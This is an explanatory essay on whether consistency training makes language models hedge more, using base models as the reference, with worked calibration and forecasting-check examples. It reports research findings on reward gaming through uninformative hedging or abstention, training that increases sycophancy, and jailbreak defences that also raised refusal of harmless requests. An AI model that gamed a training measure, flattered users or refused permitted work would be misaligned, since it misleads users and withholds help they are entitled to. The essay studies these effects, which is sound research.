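# Comparing a language model's hedging before and after consistency training, with base models as the reference

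## The comparison and the ideas it rests on

Consistency training methods reward a language model for giving matching outputs across related prompts, or across repeated samples from one prompt, without using correct answers. Developers use them to make models steadier, for instance less easily swayed by a user's stated opinion. But a model can also become more consistent by hedging more, since two vague replies seldom contradict each other. One way to look for this side effect is to ask the model the same questions before and after consistency training and find where only the later version hedges. The earlier version, called the reference model, is often the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or please raters. No published study appears to have run this whole comparison on a consistency-trained model, so the evidence comes from work on its parts.

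### One question, three versions of a model

In an example with invented numbers, a base model is given the question "In what year was the great eruption of Krakatoa?", laid out like a quiz with a blank after the word "Answer". It assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct answer, "1883", and this probability is its base confidence. After further training on example requests and good replies, the same model answers without hedging that Krakatoa erupted in 1883. After consistency training, its reply becomes "Sources differ on the year, though 1883 is often given." This is a new hedge because the reference model, the one before consistency training, gave the year without hedging.

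The facts about Krakatoa did not change, so the explanation lies somewhere in the training, but a single reply is consistent with several possibilities. The consistency objective may have favored hedged replies because they agree with one another more reliably than dates do. The model may have become better at flagging questions it tends to get wrong, but hedged too much on this one. The extra training may have damaged its recall of the date. If the new training data were full of cautious prose, any training on them might have had the same result, regardless of the objective. The 0.95 may also never have been reliable.

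### How developers build a model in stages

Each stage of training starts from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produced by the previous stage, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes one such sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. In pretraining, the largest model learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Mid-training used the same objective with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. The objective changed in post-training. The team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a verifier scores the model's attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely, then merged the five and fine-tuned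 the result on demonstrations.

Base models and post-trained models behave in visibly different ways. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model treating an instruction as text to continue. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to respond to the instruction instead. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns from human rankings which replies people prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the human comparisons.

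The training stages sometimes branch. The Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI documents in *Olmo 3* (2025), has separate "Think" and "Instruct" versions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studied 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, the Instruct version starts from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base. Comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with the base model therefore shows the combined effect of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and the preference optimization and reinforcement learning that followed. For a consistency-trained model, the closest reference is the checkpoint from which consistency training began. A comparison with the base model also includes the effects of more unrelated training.

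A model labeled "base" may also have already been trained on instruction or chat data. The K2 Team put instruction-following data into the pretraining corpus and added agent transcripts in chat format during mid-training. It also trained one of its five specialist models on instruction following together with abstention, so a new "I don't know" in the finished model may be intended. The release includes 380 intermediate checkpoints across the six models, which an investigator can use to find the stage at which a hedge first appears.

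Checkpoints also differ in which questions they answer correctly, even when the training objective stays the same. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) scored checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 4,998 Jeopardy questions. Between 90% and 100% of the way through pretraining, 277 answers went from wrong to right and 240 from right to wrong, together over a tenth of the set. These counts measure correctness, not hedging, but they show that a model ordinarily loses some correct answers as it trains. If it then hedges on those questions, the hedging may be appropriate.

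A model can also keep information that its replies stop reflecting. On one influential view, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and post-training mainly changes how the model expresses it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this view on six base models and their post-trained versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations. The probes identified the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. But post-training made answers worse on average when the task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock did not measure hedging, but the results give reason not to assume that a changed reply means changed knowledge, or that the earlier reply is the more faithful one.

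### What counts as a hedge

A hedge is a reply that avoids full commitment. It can be a qualified statement, which softens an answer ("It was possibly 1883"); a middling probability, which softens it with a number ("1883, with 60% confidence"); or an abstention, which gives no answer ("I don't know"). The Krakatoa reply above is a qualified statement because it still names a year. If it had said only "Sources differ," it would be an abstention.

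*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, points out that researchers tend to study these behaviors separately. Doing so could make the before-and-after comparison misleading. A count of "I don't know" replies would miss the Krakatoa hedge, and a training method that replaced abstentions with qualified statements would, by that measure, appear to have fixed the problem.

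A cautious-sounding reply can also be factually wrong, depending on how the hedge is worded. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the question from uncertainty that comes from the model's own ignorance. "I am not sure" expresses ignorance, whereas "sources differ" is a claim about the world. That claim is reasonable for the length of the Nile but false for the year Krakatoa erupted.

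### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. Among all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with confidence 0.7, about 70% are correct. It is a property of a whole set of answers, so no single reply can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

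$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 40 answers at confidence 0.60 and gets 18 of them right, an accuracy of 0.45 and a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 60 at confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

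If the same model instead gives every answer a confidence of 0.72, all 100 answers fall into one bin. Since 72 of them are right, confidence matches accuracy and the ECE drops to zero. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this weakness and contrast ECE with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower Brier scores are better, and in the example the score rises from about 0.16 to about 0.20, reflecting the lost information. This matters when looking for excessive hedging, because a hedging model might give middling confidence to every answer.

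Calibration also depends on which measure of confidence is used. A model's token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging can differ, so the consistency-trained model might still assign "1883" a probability of 0.95 while hedging in its answer. The base model is an appealing reference partly because base models are often better calibrated than tuned ones, at least on multiple-choice questions.

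### Rewarding agreement

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general consistency objective as an expected distance, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\bigl[\,d\bigl(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting or sampling it, such as two paraphrases. The function $f_\theta$ extracts what is compared from a model with weights $\theta$, either the text of a reply or some internal state, and $d$ measures how far apart the two results are.

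Let $d$ be 0 when two replies match in content and 1 when they do not. If the model answers "1883" to 90% of paraphrases and "1888" to the rest, two independently drawn replies disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The loss does not depend on which answer is correct, so it falls to zero if the model answers "1883" every time, "1888" every time, or "Sources differ" every time.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe a concrete version, meant to make models ignore misleading cues in a prompt. These cues include a user's wrong suggestion, which a sycophantic model goes along with, and role-play framing meant to get around a refusal (a jailbreak). Their summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the simplest case. The clean prompt is "What is 2+2?", and the model replies "4". The wrapped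 prompt adds that a math expert usually answers 5. Training teaches the model to give its clean reply, "4", to the wrapped prompt.

That is the token-level method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier. The starting model generates all the target replies before training begins, and one pass of ordinary fine-tuning does the rest. The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), leaves the replies alone and works on the model's internal state while it processes the prompt:

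$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\|\,h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at token position $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are the starting weights. The stop-gradient operator sg holds the clean activations fixed, so training changes only how the model processes the wrapped prompt. The average covers all layers but only the token positions in the text that ends both prompts, because training on every position had made the models behave erratically.

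Both methods made models better at resisting a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on the unmodified questions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model substantially more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. This is overcaution about what the model is willing to do rather than about what it knows. Irpan and colleagues did not measure calibration or hedging on factual questions, and multiple-choice accuracy would not distinguish a hedge from a wrong answer.

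### Two readings of a new hedge

One reading is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which optimization raises a measure without improving the quality it stands for. Agreement between replies is used as a measure of reliability, on the assumption that a model with a well-founded answer will give it however the question is worded. If training raises agreement by replacing answers with noncommittal sentences, the model has not become more reliable. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for much wider use of consistency objectives, warn of models settling into "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction". They present this as a risk to design against and report no measurement of it. There is firmer evidence that training for agreement can increase sycophancy. When Africa and Mani applied ACT to models they had deliberately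 made sycophantic, sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

The rival interpretation is learned humility, meaning that new hedging is concentrated on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the reference model errs on 15% of its committed answers, and the trained model newly hedges on 100 of the questions the reference model committed to. If the new hedges were random, the reference model would have been wrong on about 15 of those 100, so 70 wrong answers would indicate that the hedges track error.

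How cautious a model should be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) formalizes this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward from answering is $p - \lambda(1-p)$, so it should answer only when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it is about 0.99. If the 0.95 on Krakatoa is calibrated, abstaining makes sense only when the penalty for an error is more than 19 times the reward for a correct answer. Nothing in a pure consistency objective ties hedging to the probability of being wrong or to the penalty for it.

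Even a reward that does use correct answers can make a model abstain on many more questions than it would get wrong. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math with a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a separate reward for a correct answer. Before this training, the model was right on about 70% of the training problems it answered. When the reward for abstaining was too high, the trained model answered at most a fifth of the held-out problems, so it very likely abstained on many it could have solved. They rewarded abstention directly, which consistency training does not do, and they started from an instruction-tuned model. Still, their result shows that abstention can spread for reasons unrelated to what a model can solve.

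When there is an answer key, we can tell humility from a Goodhart effect mostly by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. Forecasts and open research questions have no key yet, so we cannot measure accuracy on them or compute ECE. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration objective also needs an outside source of correct answers, although most of their framework does not. Label-free training is most attractive for these same questions because nobody has labels for them. We can still measure the reference model's confidence on them, and it may be the only evidence that a newly cautious model once had a definite answer.

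## When consistency training rewards hedging and when it rewards commitment

It is easiest to see a hedge satisfy a consistency objective in forecasting, where the hedge can be a single number. Nobody can score a forecast before the event, but related forecasts can already contradict one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models for such contradictions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test cannot identify which. In their main results, GPT-4, a leading model at the time, violated Bayes' rule by a large margin in 58.8% of the cases they tried.

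### Forecasting 50% for everything

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question would have beaten GPT-4 on the Bayes' rule test. The rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and both sides come to 0.25 when every value is 0.5. The same forecaster passes the negation check because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the paraphrase check because its answer never changes. The remaining check covers quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, and a model can pass it by predicting the same record for every future year. Fluri and colleagues do not discuss a constant forecaster, but they do warn that passing a check guarantees nothing, even though failing one proves an error.

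*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten checks. The table below shows how a constant forecast of 0.5 does on each. The last column gives the paper's correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score on questions drawn from news articles. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Rule | With every forecast at 0.5 | Result | Correlation |
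|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 1 = 1 | passes | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.5 = 0.5 | passes | 0.13 |
| Consequence (A implies B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | passes | 0.21 |
| Sum rule for "and" and "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 1 = 1 | passes | 0.02 |
| Bounds on "and" | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | passes | 0.54 |
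| Bounds on "or" | the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | passes | −0.24 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | passes | −0.11 |
| Disjoint parts of "or" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.5 ≠ 1 | fails | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A)P(B given A) | 0.5 ≠ 0.25 | fails | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A and B and C) = P(A)P(B given A)P(C given A and B) | 0.5 ≠ 0.125 | fails | 0.75 |

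A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues mention this forecaster and name three of the checks it passes, but they expect that a model would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks without a coherent picture of the world. The constant forecaster fails the conditional check, for example. If A has probability 0.5, and B has probability 0.5 once A has happened, then the probability of both is 0.25. The forecaster answers 0.5 for that too, which contradicts its other two answers.

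The three checks it fails also tracked accuracy best on the news questions, which is mildly encouraging for anyone choosing checks to train on. But on questions from forecasting sites, the check on disjoint parts of "or" had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20. The study also covered few forecasters, all from 2024, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

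A model can also lower its negation loss by moving its forecasts only part of the way toward 0.5. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.8 and "not A" 0.4, which sum to 1.2. If it halves every forecast's distance from 0.5, the two become 0.65 and 0.45, and the excess over 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Training can therefore reduce this loss gradually by moving every forecast slightly closer to 0.5. The conditional check can penalize the same change. Forecasts of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B given A and 0.4 for both are consistent, because 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4. Halving their distances from 0.5 gives 0.65, 0.5 and 0.45, which are inconsistent because 0.65 × 0.5 is 0.325, not 0.45.

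How the loss measures a violation matters too. Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a forecast $p$ on an event and $q$ on its opposite, this is

$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.10 and give a violation of about 0.010, while forecasts of 0.98 and 0.12 have the same sum but give about 0.045. If a model's forecasts vary by a fixed amount, the penalty is larger near 0 or 1 than near 0.5, which is a further incentive to hedge.

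Nobody in that study trained a model on these measures, but Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to fit together. The system became more consistent on the checks they targeted, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern with prompting. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question cut its large negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, while its large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model could "Goodhart" consistency as a training measure. They suggest drawing checks at random, or having an adversary write checks that the model is likely to fail.

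### Adding a reward for confidence

Another remedy is to penalize the hedge directly. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which looked for a signal of truth inside a language model without using correct answers. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" ($x^+$) and one answering "no" ($x^-$). A probe then read the model's activations on each statement and gave a probability that the statement was true. They trained the probe, leaving the language model unchanged, to minimize the average over questions of

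$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is the negation check. It is zero when the probe gives 0.5 to both statements, so a probe that had learned nothing could minimize this term by itself. The second term penalizes hedging. It adds 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and nothing when they are 1 and 0.

This removes the hedge without making the probe calibrated. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for "yes", the calibrated pair of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16. The probe can reduce that loss to zero by becoming certain of either "yes" or "no", because the loss is the same with the two statements swapped. A confidence term can therefore replace underconfidence with overconfidence, so a fall in hedging after this sort of training doesn't prove improvement any more than a rise would.

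Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a different guard. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false and then fine-tunes the model on its own labels. It searches for the labeling $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}) - I(D)$$

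The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the other labeled claims, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts from a few randomly labeled examples (typically eight), then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

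Giving every claim the same label trivially satisfies predictability alone. After a long run of "True", another "True" is easy to predict. The contradiction count rules this out when the data contain suitable pairs. For example, "response A is better than response B" and "response B is better than response A" cannot both be true, so labeling everything "True" incurs a penalty. When Wen and colleagues removed the count, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions. Their rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers cannot both be true, which seems to permit labeling everything "False". Something else must therefore have kept the labels varied there, most likely the associations between claims that the model learned in pretraining.

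With the guard in place, the method reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, against 92.0% for training on correct labels and 63.0% for the probe of Burns and colleagues. It did no better than chance, as it should, when Wen and colleagues secretly defined good poems as those mentioning the sun, since nothing in the pretrained model connects a poem's quality with the sun. These results don't measure hedging, because the only labels are "True" and "False", but they do show that agreement can draw out what a pretrained model already represents if something else blocks the trivial solution.

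### When the replies are text

When replies are free text, a model can become perfectly consistent even more simply, by always abstaining. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, however the question is worded, and its wrong answers never match one another. Two replies then agree only when both are correct, so the model agrees with itself on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of paraphrase pairs. Agreement rises to 100% if the model always abstains or always gives its most likely answer, but only the second raises accuracy on this question.

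The outcome of training then depends partly on the model's initial mix of replies. Suppose each reply earns a reward equal to the chance that another reply matches it, and training makes replies with above-average rewards more common. A model that starts with 70% correct answers, 5% abstentions and 25% scattered errors has an average reward of 0.7² + 0.05², or about 0.49. The correct answer earns 0.70 and becomes more common, while abstention earns 0.05 and disappears. On a harder question, the model might start with 10% correct answers, 20% abstentions and 70% scattered errors. Abstention then earns the highest reward and eventually replaces all other replies.

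In this simple picture, the model starts abstaining on questions where its answers were already scattered, which are often questions it gets wrong. It could therefore seem to have learned when it is likely to be wrong, even though training never showed it which answers were correct. On popular misconceptions, however, the model becomes more committed to its error. If 40% of its replies repeat one error and 30% are correct, training reinforces the error because it is the most common reply.

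The picture also treats each question separately, whereas "I don't know" is the same sentence for every question. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a definition that brings this out. They define the coherence of a list of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, with each answer conditioned on those before it:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

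Answering "I don't know" to every question is the free-text version of labeling every claim "True". Take 100 questions, again with invented numbers. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.7 regardless of the others, the list of correct answers has a coherence of 100 × log₂ 0.7, or about −51. Suppose it also gives the first "I don't know" a probability of only 0.01, but each later one 0.99 because it follows a run of the same reply. The list of abstentions has a coherence of about −8, which is far higher, even though the model was very unlikely to abstain on any question taken alone.

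Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence is still a sound guide when the pretrained model closely approximates the distribution of right answers. Their theorem combines coherence with some labeled examples and guarantees only a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases. They rely on a conjecture to extend this to optimizing coherence alone. In a small experiment, they had a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to grade-school math problems in light of its other answers, without changing its weights. When each revision relied only on the latest answers, the model occasionally collapsed onto a narrow set of replies. Drawing half of the revisions from the original context made this less common, and average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. They did not report whether the collapsed replies were hedges.

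Staying close to the original model serves the same purpose in weight training. Developers often subtract a penalty for drift, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. If the trained model always gives the same reply, the divergence is −ln *p*, where *p* is the starting model's probability for that reply. This is 0.36 for an answer that began at 70% and 4.6 for an abstention that began at 1%. With β = 0.05, the penalty favors the answer, since always answering scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.98 and always abstaining scores 0.77. But the unchanged model scores only 0.49, so training that drifted to constant abstention would still raise the score unless β were above about 0.11. The penalty for abstaining is much smaller if the starting model already often abstains, which is one reason to expect different results from a base model and from a chat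 model that has learned to decline.

The developer also decides what counts as agreement. If two abstentions score zero, a model earns nothing by always abstaining. That rule does not affect qualified statements, because two answers of "possibly 1883" still match. Scoring by word overlap favors stock phrases even more, since two sound explanations may share few words, while two copies of "it depends on many factors" share all of them.

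### What training runs have produced

This kind of collapse is a risk in training video models. Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, trained a model that answers visual questions by generating a short video, for instance by painting the object a user describes in red. They warn that directly rewarding agreement among the model's current outputs can teach it to paint nothing, since blank answers always match. They therefore worked out a consensus answer for each input before reinforcement learning, kept it fixed, and rewarded outputs for matching it. A model that drifts toward blank answers then loses reward wherever the consensus was not blank. The overlap between painted and correct regions rose from 0.402 to 0.582, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

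One of Ni and colleagues' tasks measured abstention. The model had to mark an object in an image, or leave the image unmarked if the object was absent. Before training, it marked the right spot in 96.2% of the images that contained the object, but left only 0.6% of the others unmarked. The researchers sampled ten outputs per image and took "absent" as the consensus unless at least nine markers fell close together, because they expected spurious markers to scatter. After training on these consensus answers, the model's accuracy was 99.1%. Half of the images lacked the object, so it must have left at least 98% of those unmarked. Training without labels taught the model when to abstain, but the researchers supplied the rule that scattered answers mean "absent", which suits a task where errors rarely coincide.

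Majority-vote rewards for text work similarly. The model answers a question several times, and each reply earns a reward if it matches the most common answer. If seven of ten replies are "1883", training pushes the model toward "1883". If three are "I don't know" and the other seven each give a different date, abstention wins the vote unless the developer excludes it. Self-confidence rewards, which favor concentrating probability on a few replies, can also reward abstention, because a model can be certain that it will say "I don't know". Wen and colleagues note that contemporary studies of such rewards focused mostly on math and coding problems with one family of models, Qwen. These problems have definite answers, so they give little indication of what would happen on questions where a model might reasonably hedge.

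*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) includes open-ended questions in its study of systems that look up documents before answering. The training rewarded each reply for sharing words with replies to paraphrases of the same question. For questions with long answers, it used only this reward and a small KL penalty meant to prevent reward hacking, without any correct answers for comparison. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of replies that a larger model judged correct rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5, which contains requests for simple explanations, but fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions, which contains search queries. The larger model judged replies to be more consistent after training on both.

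These results show that the model did not start answering every question with the same stock sentence. Word overlap between replies on ELI5 rose only from 8.6 to 14.6, whereas a model that always gave the same reply would have scored near 100. In a separate test on short trivia answers, a smaller model trained only for consistency got 51.5% of answers exactly right, so it abstained on at most 48.5%. Training could still have made the wording somewhat vaguer, because the study measured accuracy and similarity, and a carefully worded general answer can score well on both.

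De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, measured a form of hedging and found that it fell after training. They trained an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 4.5 billion effective parameters to argue moral dilemmas, using the model itself to judge which of two arguments was better. The training rewarded argument quality, so it was not consistency training in the strict sense, although a judgment that changed when the two arguments swapped places counted as a tie. On ambiguous dilemmas outside the training set, the share of verdicts that flipped when the options changed order fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. On requests for everyday advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The model itself scored those replies, but scores from a larger model that took no part in the training also showed a drop, of 10.6 percentage points.

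The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute the change in style to the reward, which favored words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature they tracked. A judge that favored caveats might have made the model hedge more. They trained each version only once, but two variants of the training also made the model more consistent without improving its judgment.

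The same trained model became less decisive when judging human-written arguments. It left 47.3% of pairs without a settled winner, up from 33.5% before training. In most of these pairs, its preference flipped with the order of presentation, but explicit ties also rose, from 3.6% to 8.8%. Comparing only the model's advice before and after training would therefore have shown less hedging, even though it declared more ties as a judge.

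## What a base model's confidence measures

A change in hedging is hard to interpret unless the reference model's confidence tracked its accuracy. When a base model gives "1883" a probability of 0.95, it is predicting how a text will continue. Pretraining never checks the date against the historical record, but the way it scores predictions often makes that probability a good estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

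### Why predicting text favors calibration

During pretraining, a model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is called log loss. Suppose that, on questions of some kind, the leading answer turns out to be correct with frequency $q$, and the model gives it probability $p$. The average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

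Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true frequency. If the answer is correct 60% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the average loss is 0.696, compared with 0.673 for a probability of 0.6. Training can remove this excess loss by lowering the model's confidence on all such questions at once, without teaching it any new facts. Because systematic overconfidence is easy to correct, a long training run is unlikely to leave much of it.

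A model can be calibrated and still get most answers wrong. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to this in Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight did only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, but calibration error fell steadily with size as the larger models' confidence shrank into a lower and narrower range. A calibrated base model may therefore have no firm answer for later training to turn into a hedge.

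### Multiple-choice questions and the role of format

Most of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a single token, such as "B", stands for the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the probabilities the largest models assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were right, across a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

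Small changes in format could make calibration worse. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing twenty examples. Choosing "none of the above" is not quite abstaining, but the result is a reason to be cautious about reading much into a base model's failure to abstain. The model may name an answer because answers usually follow questions in text, not because the evidence for that answer is strong.

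He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, traced part of this sensitivity to two kinds of uncertainty that one probability mixes together. If $x$ is the question, $y$ a reply and $F$ the format of that reply, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The raw probability a base model gives an answer depends on both its confidence in the answer and its chance of using the expected format. Suppose a model would choose C 90% of the time when its reply begins with a letter, but its reply begins with a letter only 30% of the time. The raw probability of C is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which makes the model look far less confident than it is. He and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples. Adding five examples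 mostly removed it by showing the models what a reply should look like.

The same equation is useful for hedges, although He et al. did not study them. "Sources differ" and "1883" are replies in different formats. If consistency training makes the first format more common, the raw probability of "1883" must fall. But "1883" may still make up 95% of the replies that name a year. Someone comparing raw probabilities before and after training could therefore mistake a change in phrasing for a loss of confidence in the date.

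### From tokens to meanings

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in free-text answers. "1883", "It erupted in 1883" and "The eruption took place in August 1883" give the same year but begin with different tokens, and the probability of "The" doesn't measure the model's confidence in the date. Token calibration is measured across all the tokens in a text, including articles, commas and the endings of half-written words, so a model could be well calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident about dates.

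Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration extends to meaning anyway. They define a function $B$ that sorts replies to a question into classes with the same meaning. The model's probability for class $k$ is the sum of its probabilities for every reply in that class:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\, B_x(z)=k} p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

They drew 50 replies to each question, reduced each to a short answer, and grouped the answers that matched. If 35 of the 50 replies give 1883, the model's semantic confidence is 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.70, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

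Their explanation extends the argument from log loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions, but its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every reply that gives the leading answer by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6. The average loss falls by about 0.023 per question, the same as in the earlier example. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss.

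To conclude from that theorem that real models are calibrated, we also need to show that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn, and that the theorem's adjustment is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved these two claims. The second is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To make all replies that end in "1883" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of opening words such as "It" and "The", which it can do only if the question alone is enough to predict which answers it is likely to reach. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for direct answers but makes no such prediction for answers reached through a long calculation.

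More than 650 experiments largely confirmed this. They covered four model families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of trivia questions and two of math problems. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Small models did about as well as large ones, whereas larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

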